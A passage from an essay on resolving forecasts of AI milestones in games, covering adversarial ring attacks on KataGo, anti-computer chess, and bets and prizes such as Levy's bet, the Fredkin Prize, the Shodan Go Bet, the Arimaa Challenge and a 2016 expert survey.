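Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against KataGo with a moderate search of 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

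Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at greater length, along with two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they alternated between training a defender against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the latest defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against all three defences. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the program it attacked.

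| Defence | Attack | Win rate (defender's visits per move) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 6% |
| The same | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last attacker in the race | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| The same | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
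| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones where it expected to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine learned to carry out this attack by hand too. It works less well when KataGo searches more.

The defences were all partly effective. They increased the compute needed for an attack, and the separately trained attacker won almost no games once the arms-race program had 4,096 visits. But that program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the version it started from, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The transformer result also needs careful interpretation, because training the attacker took several times as much compute as training the program. However, the original attacker, which was trained against KataGo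 and had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits, despite otherwise playing at a beginner's level.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs. In positions from 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the average probability of falling for the ring from 70% to 24%. But these positions came from an existing attack, and all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences did well against old attacks but badly against new ones.

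KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is evidence about ordinary games, and only weak evidence about games against an opponent who is trying to build a circular group. In Go Magic's undated interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

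### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI invited the public to play against its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, and look for weaknesses. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had known clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program, but did not know how far this was true of the new one. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) gives 7,215 wins and 42 losses, the 99.4% win rate mentioned earlier. GamesBeat reports that 459 games passed before the first human win.

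One team was responsible for ten of the program's 42 losses, and only three other teams won three games in a row. Without those ten losses, the program's win rate would have been 99.6%. According to The Verge Today's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI's Dota 2 gods*, 3,140 of the program's wins came when the humans abandoned the game. Excluding those wins but counting all 42 losses, the rate was 99.0%. The totals aren't enough to tell whether the team with ten wins had found a flaw or was simply very good.

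MaNa's win over AlphaStar in January 2019 is a clearer case, because how he won is visible in the game. He flew a transport to AlphaStar's base and dropped two powerful units. When AlphaStar brought its whole army home, he picked them up and flew away. When the army set out again, he came back. A human opponent would have left a few units at home or built an aircraft to catch the transport. AlphaStar kept marching back and forth while MaNa built an army strong enough to beat it.

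DeepMind used a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so nobody could check whether the manoeuvre would have worked against the versions that had beaten MaNa in December.

### Anti-computer chess

Chess players had looked for weaknesses of this kind long before computers beat the champion. David Levy, the master who played Chess 4.7 in 1978, described his method as doing nothing but doing it well. He kept the position closed, avoided early fights and waited for the program to get itself into trouble. This worked because programs could not search far enough ahead to detect dangers that developed slowly, as with the bishop that lost Fritz 3 a game at Bad Godesberg.

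Kasparov tried something similar against Deep Blue. In the third game of their 1997 match, he opened by moving his queen's pawn one square, a rare choice meant to take the machine out of its library of prepared openings, but he only drew. Such openings also take the human away from the positions they know best. Anti-computer play worked better in November 2003, when he locked the pawns in the third game against X3D Fritz, and the program shuffled its pieces without a plan and lost.

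In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading chess program, in a three-minute game that lasted 271 moves. He closed the position and waited. Rybka rated its own side as better, so it gave up material to avoid a draw under the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

Anti-computer chess no longer wins games against the best programs. The last well-known human win over a leading program at tournament speed was Ruslan Ponomariov's against Fritz in Bilbao in November 2005. Programs now look much further ahead, and neural networks help them judge closed positions. They can still overrate an advantage that isn't enough to break down a solid defence, so a well-prepared human may sometimes get a draw, but chess has no known equivalent of Pelrine's 14 wins at Go.

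In chess, players knew about the weakness before the machines won, and it largely disappeared in stronger programs. In Go, people discovered a weakness years after the milestone, in programs far stronger than the one that had reached it.

### Practising against a program that doesn't change

Humans also have exploitable habits, and professionals prepare for each other's, but humans differ from these programs partly because they adapt. Kasparov lost the first game to Deep Blue in 1996, changed his approach and won the match. According to Tseng and colleagues, a novice who has been told about the ring can defend against it, while JBXKata005 failed to defend against it in all 15 of Pelrine's games. In 2006 Kramnik overlooked a mate in one move, a mistake as bad as any of KataGo's, but nobody could have made him repeat it.

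The comparison somewhat favors humans, because nobody can make a copy of Lee Sedol that doesn't learn and play a million games against it to find his weaknesses. Humans may look robust partly because no one can search them for flaws this way. There is a little evidence from vision, where tiny changes to an image can fool a program. Tseng and colleagues note that people seem largely immune to such changes, but that researchers are still investigating this.

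Practice against a frozen program can matter more than strength. Suppose a human wins only 1% of games against a program that always answers the same moves in the same way. In a six-game match without practice, the chance of winning at least one game is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With 300 practice games beforehand, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a human who finds one can replay it in every match game with the same colour. Programmers can prevent this by adding some randomness to the program's choices, but that doesn't help against the ring, which doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

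Before the 2015 shogi matches, the professionals practised against frozen programs, and two of them won by exploiting weaknesses in those programs. Takuya Nagase beat Selene after declining to promote a bishop, which is legal but almost never useful. Selene didn't recognise the move, failed to answer a check and lost by an illegal move. In the last game, Chikara Akutsu set a trap for AWAKE that an amateur had already used to win a million-yen prize. AWAKE dropped its bishop into the trap, and its developer resigned after only 21 moves. These wins count under the rules of the event, but they are poor evidence of which side was better at shogi.

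Letting developers repair the program between games shifts the advantage from attackers to developers. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes relatively little computing; in their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much. The improved attacker that beat the 2023 KataGo won only 56% of games against the old one, instead of 97%, so attacks can go out of date as well. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether "a program" may be repaired between games.

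### Whether the milestone still counts

On the simplest view, a later exploit doesn't change how a question resolved. A question about AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol resolved when AlphaGo won. Perfect play is out of reach, so every practical Go program must have some weakness. If finding one could reverse a resolution, no question would ever close and no forecaster would ever receive a final score. Four years after Pelrine's win, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still states that programs have surpassed the highest human level in Go and chess.

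This is right for a forecast that names an event, but many people who quote such forecasts want to know, more broadly, whether humans can still win. The match is only evidence about that, and it might have gone differently if Lee had known what weaknesses to look for. Nobody can test the 2016 program now, but Wang and colleagues describe an attack by another team on a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. The attack won 65% of games at 800 visits, a setting at which they rate AlphaZero at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

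Others, including the post about "no superhuman Go AIs", conclude that the claim of superiority has to be narrowed. The post's best argument is that a program lost 14 games out of 15 to a prepared amateur. If sustained superiority includes rematches for which the human has had time to prepare, that program doesn't have it. In 2021, a 2% chance that any human would win most of 15 even games against the strongest program on KGS by the end of 2023 would have seemed too high. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.96, almost the worst possible.

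It is hard to decide how far to narrow the claim. KataGo still beats professionals who play ordinary Go, and Pelrine did not discover the ring attack by himself. He learned it from a program that took 2,223 GPU-days to produce. He could be said to have had a machine's help, but professionals also study with programs and keep their titles. "Stronger than any human who has not studied a specific attack on this version" is accurate, but it would have to be revised for each new version or attack.

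A third approach is to forecast robustness, meaning freedom from flaws that an opponent can use repeatedly, as a separate milestone. The card-game programs that were level with each other but 28 points apart against a trained opponent are a good argument for this, because no single date could describe both results. One possible definition comes from Tseng and colleagues, who call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its games and consistently get a substantially better result, even when an all-knowing observer picks the moments. None of the programs they defended met this standard.

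Robustness is much easier to disprove than to establish. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring weakness. A question that resolved "yes" if no exploit was known would have resolved "yes" throughout that time, and would have measured how hard people had looked. A usable question has to specify how much effort goes into finding exploits. It could require a program to face a six-month public challenge, with a prize large enough to attract experts, unlimited practice against an identical copy and no changes to the program, and resolve "yes" only if no entrant wins more than five of 20 official games. The result would not rule out an attack discovered later, but forecasters could assign the question a probability and a judge could resolve it.

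## Bets, prizes and online questions with written terms

Forecasters risk little by being vague when nothing depends on the outcome. Once money or a public score does, people have to agree on what would count, and they often discover late which details they forgot. The table compares five such agreements made before the event.

| Agreement | Fixed beforehand | Left open | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
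| Levy's bet, 1968–1978 | One named player, ten years, the stakes | Number of games, what a tie meant, the exact deadline | A match that Levy won 3½–1½ |
| Fredkin Prize, 1980–1997 | Three levels of chess strength, with a sum for each | What the top level meant in short descriptions of the prize | Ratings for the lower levels, Deep Blue's 1997 match for the top one |
| Shodan Go Bet, 1997–2010 | One named player, ten games, the deadline, $1,000 | Thinking time, most of the hardware terms, how strong the player would be by then | A match that Tromp won 4–0 |
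| Arimaa Challenge, 2004–2015 | Three defenders, ordinary hardware, a new attempt each year | How strong the defenders would be | The program Sharp's 7–2 win |
| Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" | Four tests that a single system must pass | Pauses, and what the system may already know | A demonstration |

### Levy's ten-year bet

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet him £500 that this was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. The computer scientists Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki later bet against Levy for £250 each. Around 1974 Michie added another £250, bringing the total to £1,250, more than Levy's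 annual earnings when he made the original bet.

The bet named Levy as the opponent, which avoided any argument over who counts as a master or a champion. The bet was also for a tournament match, so Chess 4.7's blitz win over him did not count.

Nobody wrote Levy's bet down, and two sources give different deadlines for it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls shaking hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978. According to Carnegie Mellon University's press release *Chess match* (1977), he would win if he did not lose to a computer "before August of 1978".

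The one-month difference could have mattered. The deciding match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, and Levy later wrote that it ran through August and September. Under the press release's wording, he had won the bet before the match began, but by his own recollection the deadline passed during it. If Chess 4.7 had won the match in September, Levy would have had a reasonable case for keeping his money.

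The parties hadn't settled what counted as a match either. The press release announced one against an earlier version of the program, Chess 4.5, at Carnegie Mellon on 1 April 1977. Levy could have a rematch if he lost or tied, but the computer could not have one that session if he won. The program was rated 2070 and Levy 2375 on the United States Chess Federation's scale, which gives the program an expected score of 0.15 per game. Hans Berliner, whose backgammon program later beat Villa, put Chess 4.5's chance of winning at about one in ten. Levy won the first of two planned games, which made the second unnecessary.

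The rematch rule made the bet harder for the machine's side to win, but the other terms favoured that side. Any program could challenge Levy at any time in ten years, and he recalls also beating MacHack, a program at MIT. Suppose five programs had each had a one-in-ten chance of beating him. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even though Levy was the clear favourite every time. If each winner then had to beat him again at the same odds, each program's chance of winning both times would be 1%, and the chance that at least one of the five did so would be about 5%. A rule like this guards against a lucky first win, as long as the parties agree on it before anybody has won.

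Under the 1978 terms, the Toronto match was over six games and a tie was enough for Levy, whereas in 1977 a tie would have led to a rematch. In a chess column that November, Levy (1978) admitted that the program had been far harder to beat than he had thought possible. In the first game he underestimated a sacrifice and got a terrible position, but the program failed to win an ending in which it was three pawns up. He won the second and third games by waiting for it to weaken its own position.

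With 2½ points from three games, Levy needed only one draw in the remaining three to keep his money. In the fourth game he tried, as an experiment, to calculate tactics better than the program, and lost. He went back to waiting in the fifth and won, and they did not play the sixth.

A final score of 3½–1½ implies a rating lead of 147 points. Levy thought he could have finished at 3½–½, which implies a lead of 338, by taking no risks in the fourth game. He put the real gap at 200 points or more. Under the terms, he had no reason to win by a wide margin once he was ahead, so the score is a poor measure of the program's strength, even though it settles who won the bet.

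### Payment, and what McCarthy had meant

Three of the four losers paid promptly. Levy wrote to a computer chess newsletter in February 1979 that the fourth, Kozdrowicki, had not paid and had "refused to respond in a positive fashion" to calls and letters. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints the letter. Kozdrowicki owed £250, a fifth of the total. No third party held the stakes, and no arbiter could order him to pay.

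Levy was more careful in a side bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov in 1977. They bet a case of Scotch against a case of vodka on whether a computer could correctly play one chess ending, rook and pawn against rook. They named Yuri Averbakh, the president of the Soviet chess federation and an authority on endings, as arbiter. About a year later Levy learned that he had lost and owed Arlazarov the Scotch.

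McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter saying that he did not mind losing. He explained that he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, whereas the strongest programs of 1978 relied on brute force, examining huge numbers of positions with little understanding of any of them. The bet did not specify how the program had to work, so McCarthy would have won if Chess 4.7 had beaten Levy, even though he had not predicted that kind of progress and did not much like it.

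The bet also leaves McCarthy's forecast hard to score. He accepted even stakes, so he presumably thought his chance of winning was above 50%, but the bet doesn't show how far above. His Brier score would be 0.26 if his probability was 51%, about the same as for a 50% forecast, and 0.90 if it was 95%.

Levy won a second bet, for $1,000, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then offered $1,000, with no deadline, to whoever first beat him, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. Deep Thought took the prize at the end of 1989 by winning all four games, as Levy had predicted. Levy had given up competitive chess against people in 1978 and was out of practice, but he thought this made no difference because Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best. McCarthy's event took 21 years instead of ten, a much smaller error than Simon and Newell's factor of four.

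### The Fredkin Prize

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a prize at Carnegie Mellon for progress in computer chess, with three levels worth $5,000, $10,000 and $100,000. The organisers used human players' existing rating system for the two lower levels. Lower levels give forecasters something to check long before the final event.

The first award went to Ken Thompson and Joe Condon for their chess machine Belle. *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* (Amarel, 1984) describes it as an award for the first system "to achieve a Master rating in tournament chess". The condition is clear because the chess federation publishes its ratings, but later accounts still give inconsistent dates. The Chessprogramming wiki dates Belle's achievement to 1981 in one list and 1983 in another. Amarel's notice is from January 1984 and calls the award recent, which fits 1983 better.

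Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later worked on Deep Blue, wrote in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, that his team was claiming the middle prize, which was for the first chess computer to perform at over 2500 for 25 consecutive games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the games had to be in human tournaments. His team's computer, Deep Thought, had performed at about 2660. Hsu noted that the claim was not official until the United States Chess Federation had certified the results, so an outside body with no stake in the prize made the decision.

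Reports soon replaced the number with a title. Time described the award as being for the first computer with a grandmaster rating. The Chessprogramming wiki uses "international master status" in one place and "Grandmaster level" in another, although international master is a much lower title.

The written threshold was closer to the lower title. The American federation's ratings were higher than FIDE's, by 70 to 100 points according to Hsu and by about 150 according to Levy. Levy, an international master, put his own strength in 1978 at about 2510 on the American scale, so a machine that barely met the terms would have been about as good as he was.

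Deep Thought did much better than that. By Hsu's conversion, its 2660 equaled 2560 to 2590 on FIDE's scale. Bent Larsen, the Danish grandmaster it beat that November, was rated 2560. The Fredkin Prize's terms are still too low a bar for scoring an old forecast about "the first grandmaster program", because they required only the weaker standard and the winner just happened to meet the higher one as well.

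A run of 25 games is also much better evidence than a short match. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, the average over 25 games has a standard error of 0.08, or about 55 rating points near an even score. The games had to be consecutive, but a team could choose which 25 to count and claim the prize on its best run. Deep Thought had played 42 rated games by then, which contain 18 different runs of 25, but with a margin of 160 points it hardly needed this advantage.

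### The top prize, in four wordings

In Amarel's notice, the largest prize is for "a world champion computer chess system". This could mean a computer that holds the human world title, which Simon and Newell had predicted. It could also mean the best chess computer, but a world championship for computers had existed since 1974, so a system would already have qualified when the prize was created.

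When IBM's team received the money in 1997, news reports described the winning feat differently. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported that the prize was for the first time a computer beat a world chess champion, while GameSpot's *Deep Blue Team Wins, Again* reported that it was for the first time a computer beat "a chess Grandmaster".

GameSpot's version can't be right, because Deep Thought beat Larsen in a regular tournament in November 1988 and its builders claimed only the intermediate prize the next month. Anyone who used that article to settle a question about the $100,000 prize would have dated the qualifying event eight and a half years too early.

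The Los Angeles Times is much closer, but "beat a world chess champion" leaves out the length and speed of the contest, which decided who was paid. The team received the prize for beating the champion in a regulation match. Neither Pentium Genius's defeat of Kasparov in two 25-minute games in 1994 nor Deep Blue's single win in February 1996 had earned anyone the $100,000. The rules appeared in a computer chess journal as Berliner (1991), *Rules for Awarding the Fredkin Prize for Chess*, six years before anyone qualified for the top prize.

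Two reports of the same award, published within days of each other, gave different conditions, which machines met in different decades. Such differences are normal because a newspaper has one sentence for the terms of a prize. They matter to forecasters because question writers often name "credible media reports" as the source that will settle a question.

The Fredkin Foundation's chess prize was easier to judge than its prize for mathematical discovery by computer, for which there was no existing rating list to use. A committee led by the mathematician Woody Bledsoe first had to define the rules for the mathematics prize. Its members included Levy's old opponent John McCarthy.

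### The Shodan Go Bet

In 1997, Darren Cook, a programmer who studied computer Go, asked other programmers when a program would first reach shodan, the first amateur dan rank. The best programs were then at about 1-kyu, one rank below, according to computer-go.info. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist and 1-kyu player, found the answers too optimistic. He wrote that he would happily bet $1,000 on not being "beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011", and Cook accepted.

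This sentence is better than most published forecasts. It specifies the human, the number of games and the date, and it settles what happens in a tie, since a player who draws a match 5–5 has not been beaten. It doesn't mention thinking time. The two men met in the last four days before the deadline.

In the autumn of 2010 they were still negotiating the time limits. They first planned on 40 minutes each plus 20 seconds a move, but the usual Go servers did not support that kind of clock. A flat 40 minutes would have hurt the program badly, because an operator had to carry each move between a real board and the computer. At five seconds a move over 240 moves, this would use up 20 minutes, half of the program's time. They agreed on 90 minutes each, then five minutes for every 20 moves.

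Agreeing on hardware took even longer. The original terms let Cook use whatever he could bring to the playing site. That was sensible in 1997 but looked odd once programs could run on remote machines over the internet. Cook thought two or three networked computers were reasonable but a cluster of twenty was not. Tromp was happy with a cluster, and they discussed a limit of $5,000. They eventually required a computer in the room for the first two games and allowed a remote one for the rest. Ten days before the match, Cook had still not chosen a program, and he could choose a different one for every game.

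They also cut the match from ten games to seven, which changed the odds. Tromp had hoped for eight. The table gives a program's chance of beating Tromp under each version, assuming one rank is worth about 100 Elo points and no game can be drawn.

| Program's strength | Wins a ten-game match (six or more) | Wins a seven-game match (four or more) |
|---|---|---|
| One rank below Tromp | 11% | 22% |
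| Equal to Tromp | 38% | 50% |
| One rank above Tromp | 73% | 78% |

The shorter match doubled the weakest program's chances, partly because shorter matches are more random and partly because an odd number of games rules out a 5–5 tie, in which Tromp would have kept his money. Ruling out a tie also raised an equal program's chance from 38% to 50%.

Tromp's own improvement mattered more. By 2010 he had been a European 2-dan for years, two ranks above his level in 1997. A program that had just reached shodan, the subject of Cook's survey, would have been one rank stronger than Tromp was when he made the bet, but one rank weaker than he was when he played. Its chance of winning therefore fell from 73% under the original terms to 22% under the final ones. The bet allowed Tromp to improve, and he had thirteen years and a $1,000 incentive to do so.

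He beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0. Cook probably did not have access to the strongest candidate, Zen, which had reached 3-dan on the KGS server in 2009, because its author did not enter it. Computer-go.info pointed out before the match that even that rank would not guarantee a win. Zen rarely met the same person more than twice on the server, so its rank did not reflect games against opponents who had practised against it.

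Zen played Tromp in a best-of-five match on KGS in January 2012 and won. By then it had reached 4 to 5 dan there, according to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). Tromp was therefore right about the bet by about a year, but it's doubtful that he was right about the survey. KGS ranks are a little easier to earn than European ones, but a program ranked 3 dan on KGS in 2009 was very likely of shodan strength, well before the deadline. The American Go E-Journal noted in 2012 that nobody had formally settled when programs reached "international shodan", the question that had started the argument.

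### The Arimaa Challenge

Levy and Tromp each defended a bet alone, so the outcome depended on one person's health, form and willingness to practise. The Arimaa Challenge spread this risk over three people. The engineer Omar Syed designed Arimaa, a board game played with chess pieces, after Deep Blue's victory. A player may make up to four steps in a turn, which gives thousands of possible turns, compared with a few dozen in chess. This made the game hard for the search methods that had succeeded in chess.

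Syed offered a prize to the first program that beat top human players while running on ordinary hardware. This condition ruled out purpose-built chips like IBM's, so winning depended more on the quality of the program than on the size of the budget. Under the rules in force when the prize was eventually won, the program had to beat each of three human defenders in a separate three-game match.

A program as strong as the defenders has a one-in-two chance against each of them, and so a one-in-eight chance of passing the test by beating all three. A program 100 points stronger wins a three-game match 70% of the time but passes the whole test only 35% of the time. A program 200 points stronger passes 62% of the time. False alarms are much rarer than with a single short match, but a program that is already better than the defenders can easily fail, which delays the recorded date.

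The organisers repeated the challenge every year, however, which gave programs more chances to pass. A program evenly matched with the defenders would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in five years. The yearly schedule also gave forecasters a regular series of public results, which the Levy and Shodan bets lacked. The humans kept the prize every year from 2004 to 2014.

In 2015 Sharp, a program by David Wu, who later created KataGo, won all three matches and seven of the nine games, so it cannot have lost more than one game to any defender. The score implies a lead of 218 rating points, but nine games are a small sample, and the 95% interval runs from about −70 to +620. Because Sharp beat every defender, nobody had to ask whether it had merely found one opponent's weak spot, as people asked about Deep Blue and Kasparov.

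The terms could not guarantee deep human skill at the game. In 2015, Arimaa was a little over a decade old and had a small community of serious players, none of whom had grown up with it the way grandmasters grow up with chess. A program that beats the best three players of such a young game has met the challenge as written, but it has not necessarily passed the level that people would reach after a century of study.

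### One system, four tests

A long-running Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Its author listed four tests that a single system must pass. The system must pass a text-based Turing test strict enough for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. It must also answer questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The last test is an Atari game.

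For *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores the rooms of an underground pyramid, the system must learn the game from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and "explore all 24 rooms" after practicing for "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play".

Some of these terms are carefully drafted. The 100-hour limit, which is 21.6 million frames at the console's 60 frames a second, excludes programs that master a game only through enormous repetition. Agent57, for example, trained on more than 460 times as many frames. The phrase "visual inputs" excludes a program that reads the character's position from the console's memory. The SAT test specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020, so later changes to the exam do not affect the standard.

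The clause is much less clear about a language model that pauses the game to think. "The equivalent of" real-time play suggests that only time on the game's own clock counts, so pauses would not matter. But "standard controls" could mean the controls a person has, which do not include a pausing tool. A September 2026 run by GPT-6 Astra raised this problem, and the run's author doubted that paused play met the fine print. The *Portal* run of the same month would have raised it too, and its model also received exact coordinates, which "just visual inputs" does not allow.

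The word "learn" is also ambiguous. The author evidently had in mind a program that starts with no knowledge of the game and practises, but a language model may have read dozens of walkthroughs before its first move. Either the model needs no practice and meets the limit easily, or its reading should count as practice, which nobody knows how to convert into hours.

The SAT question does restrict what the system may have seen before. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, and other mathematics problems are allowed as long as they are arguably distinct. This made sense for a program trained on a chosen set of exams, but a model trained on much of the public web has very probably read more than ten, and outsiders usually cannot check. Read strictly, the condition could exclude almost every large language model, including ones that solve research problems in mathematics.

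The Turing test clause has the same weakness as Simon and Newell's word "champion", because it depends on a standard set by an institution. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy, who had by then moved from chess to conversation programs, led the teams that won the Loebner Prize in 1997 and 2009. The contest has not been held since 2019, so a resolver has to judge what would have won a medal.

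### Wording against intention

When the terms and their purpose lead to different answers, a resolver can follow either. The best reason to follow the wording is that everybody could read it. A forecaster who noticed the SAT condition and gave a late date read the question properly, and loses points if a resolver later decides that the condition was never important. Intentions are also hard to establish, because hundreds of forecasters may each have understood the question differently from its author, and most readers know only the title.

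Forecasters disagree about what the crowd's number measures. Some insist that it is a forecast of the listed tests and has little to do with general intelligence. Others expect many participants to answer the title without studying the list. If some participants answer the title and others forecast the tests, the median date mixes answers to two questions, and no resolution can be fair to everyone.

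The case for judging a question by its intent rather than its exact wording is strongest when a condition fails for a reason nobody cares about. Metaculus annuls some such questions. It resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts are unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Neither outcome affects anyone's score, which protects forecasters from an arbitrary decision but also denies points to those who understood the situation correctly.

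Annulling questions can also distort a forecaster's record. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 100 events, 90 of which happen, has an average Brier score of 0.09. If the site annuls four of the ten misses because they came about in unexpected ways that the question didn't fit, the average over the remaining 96 questions falls to 0.06, although the forecaster has done no better. This pattern is quite plausible, because question writers are least likely to have provided for surprising outcomes.

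It is realistic to expect about 4% of forecasting questions to be ambiguous. One estimate from January 2026 is that a system of language-model agents that writes and checks forecasting questions produces unambiguous ones about 96% of the time, a higher rate than Metaculus's. Game questions that have many conditions should be ambiguous more often than average. The question about weakly general AI, for example, requires a single system to pass four tests. If each test and the single-system requirement had an independent 96% chance of being clear when needed, the question as a whole would have an 82% chance of being clear.

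The terms of a bet between two people are easier to change fairly than those of a public question, because both bettors can agree to the change. Tromp and Cook changed the number of games, the clock and the hardware within weeks of playing. Levy could likewise accept a six-game match in 1978 after a two-game match in 1977. A public question can have thousands of participants, many of whom made their forecasts years ago and no longer visit the site. If a moderator announces that paused play counts, the forecasts of everyone who assumed otherwise become worse without their consent.

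## Scoring the 2016 survey's game milestones

Survey respondents answer in a few minutes and leave, so they can't renegotiate the terms of a forecast as two people with a bet can. Years later, an outsider has to decide whether the events they forecast have happened. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed AI researchers. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) focuses mainly on when machines will outdo people at every task, but the survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, eight of which involve games.

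Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random. Half gave the number of years until each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table gives median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Milestone | What a program must do | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within ten years |
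|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Beat the top players, "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played" | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% |
| StarCraft II | Beat the best humans "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen" | 2, 5, 10 | 70% |
| Random game | Play a randomly chosen computer game "about as well as a human novice" after under ten minutes of play | 5, 10, 15 | 25% |
| Angry Birds | Play new levels "better than the best human players" | 2, 4, 6 | 90% |
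| All Atari games | Beat "professional game testers on all Atari games" without game-specific knowledge | 5, 10, 15 | 50% |
| Atari in 20 minutes | Beat "human novices on 50% of Atari games" with 20 minutes of practice | 2, 5, 10 | 40% |
| Explanation | Explain a machine's moves, in any computer game that machines play well, so that the account "feels concise and complete to a layman" | 5, 10, 15 | 30% |
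| Poker | Play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70% |

The Go milestone is much harder than AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol because it limits a program to about as many practice games as Lee had played. According to the survey question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life, so a program would have one two-thousandth of AlphaGo's practice.

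The two halves of the sample often disagreed. For Atari in 20 minutes, one half put the chance at 90% after ten years and the other at 40%. Grace and colleagues found a similar effect in all their prediction questions. The groups were also small. Only 24 of the 352 respondents answered the StarCraft question across both forms, so each of its medians probably reflects the views of about a dozen researchers.

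### What "feasible" means

Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if a top lab could do it in under a year after deciding to try. They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to try. This is sensible because choices can delay a milestone, and a researcher may know what the technology can do without knowing what companies will spend their money on. Professional shogi players delayed a milestone for years by declining to play, and a company can do the same by working on something else.

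But feasibility isn't an event, so even a clairvoyant might be unable to settle the question. If a lab publicly demonstrates the task, that proves it was feasible. If no lab does the task, the clairvoyant would have to know what would have happened had one tried, and nothing in the public record can prove that the task was infeasible.

Angry Birds is the clearest case. The player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and researchers have held an annual contest for programs since 2012. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the programs face new levels and receive only screenshots, with no access to the game's internal physics. People were still ahead in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. The survey's respondents had expected this milestone to be among the first reached, with an even chance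 by 2020, but no program had reached it by early 2023.

Patrick Levermore, who scored the survey for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thought the main reason was that no lab had seriously tried. If so, the milestone may have been feasible for years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that academic groups with modest computing resources had won the contest in most years. They also report that the organisers suspected deep learning was poorly suited to the task, which would fit the same results but mean that the milestone may not have been feasible at all.

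Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019 and replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" so a judge could check the outcome. They also tightened three of the game milestones. The Angry Birds program now had to win the contest's own match between people and machines, the Atari program had to learn without human demonstrations, and the explanations had to help a novice improve at the game.

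These versions are easier to judge, but the change made the two surveys harder to compare. If a milestone's date moved earlier, researchers had clearly become more optimistic, because the new condition is harder to meet. If it moved later, as the Angry Birds date did from 2020 to 2022, they might have become less optimistic, or they might only have been allowing for the delay between what labs can do and what they do.

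### Levermore's score

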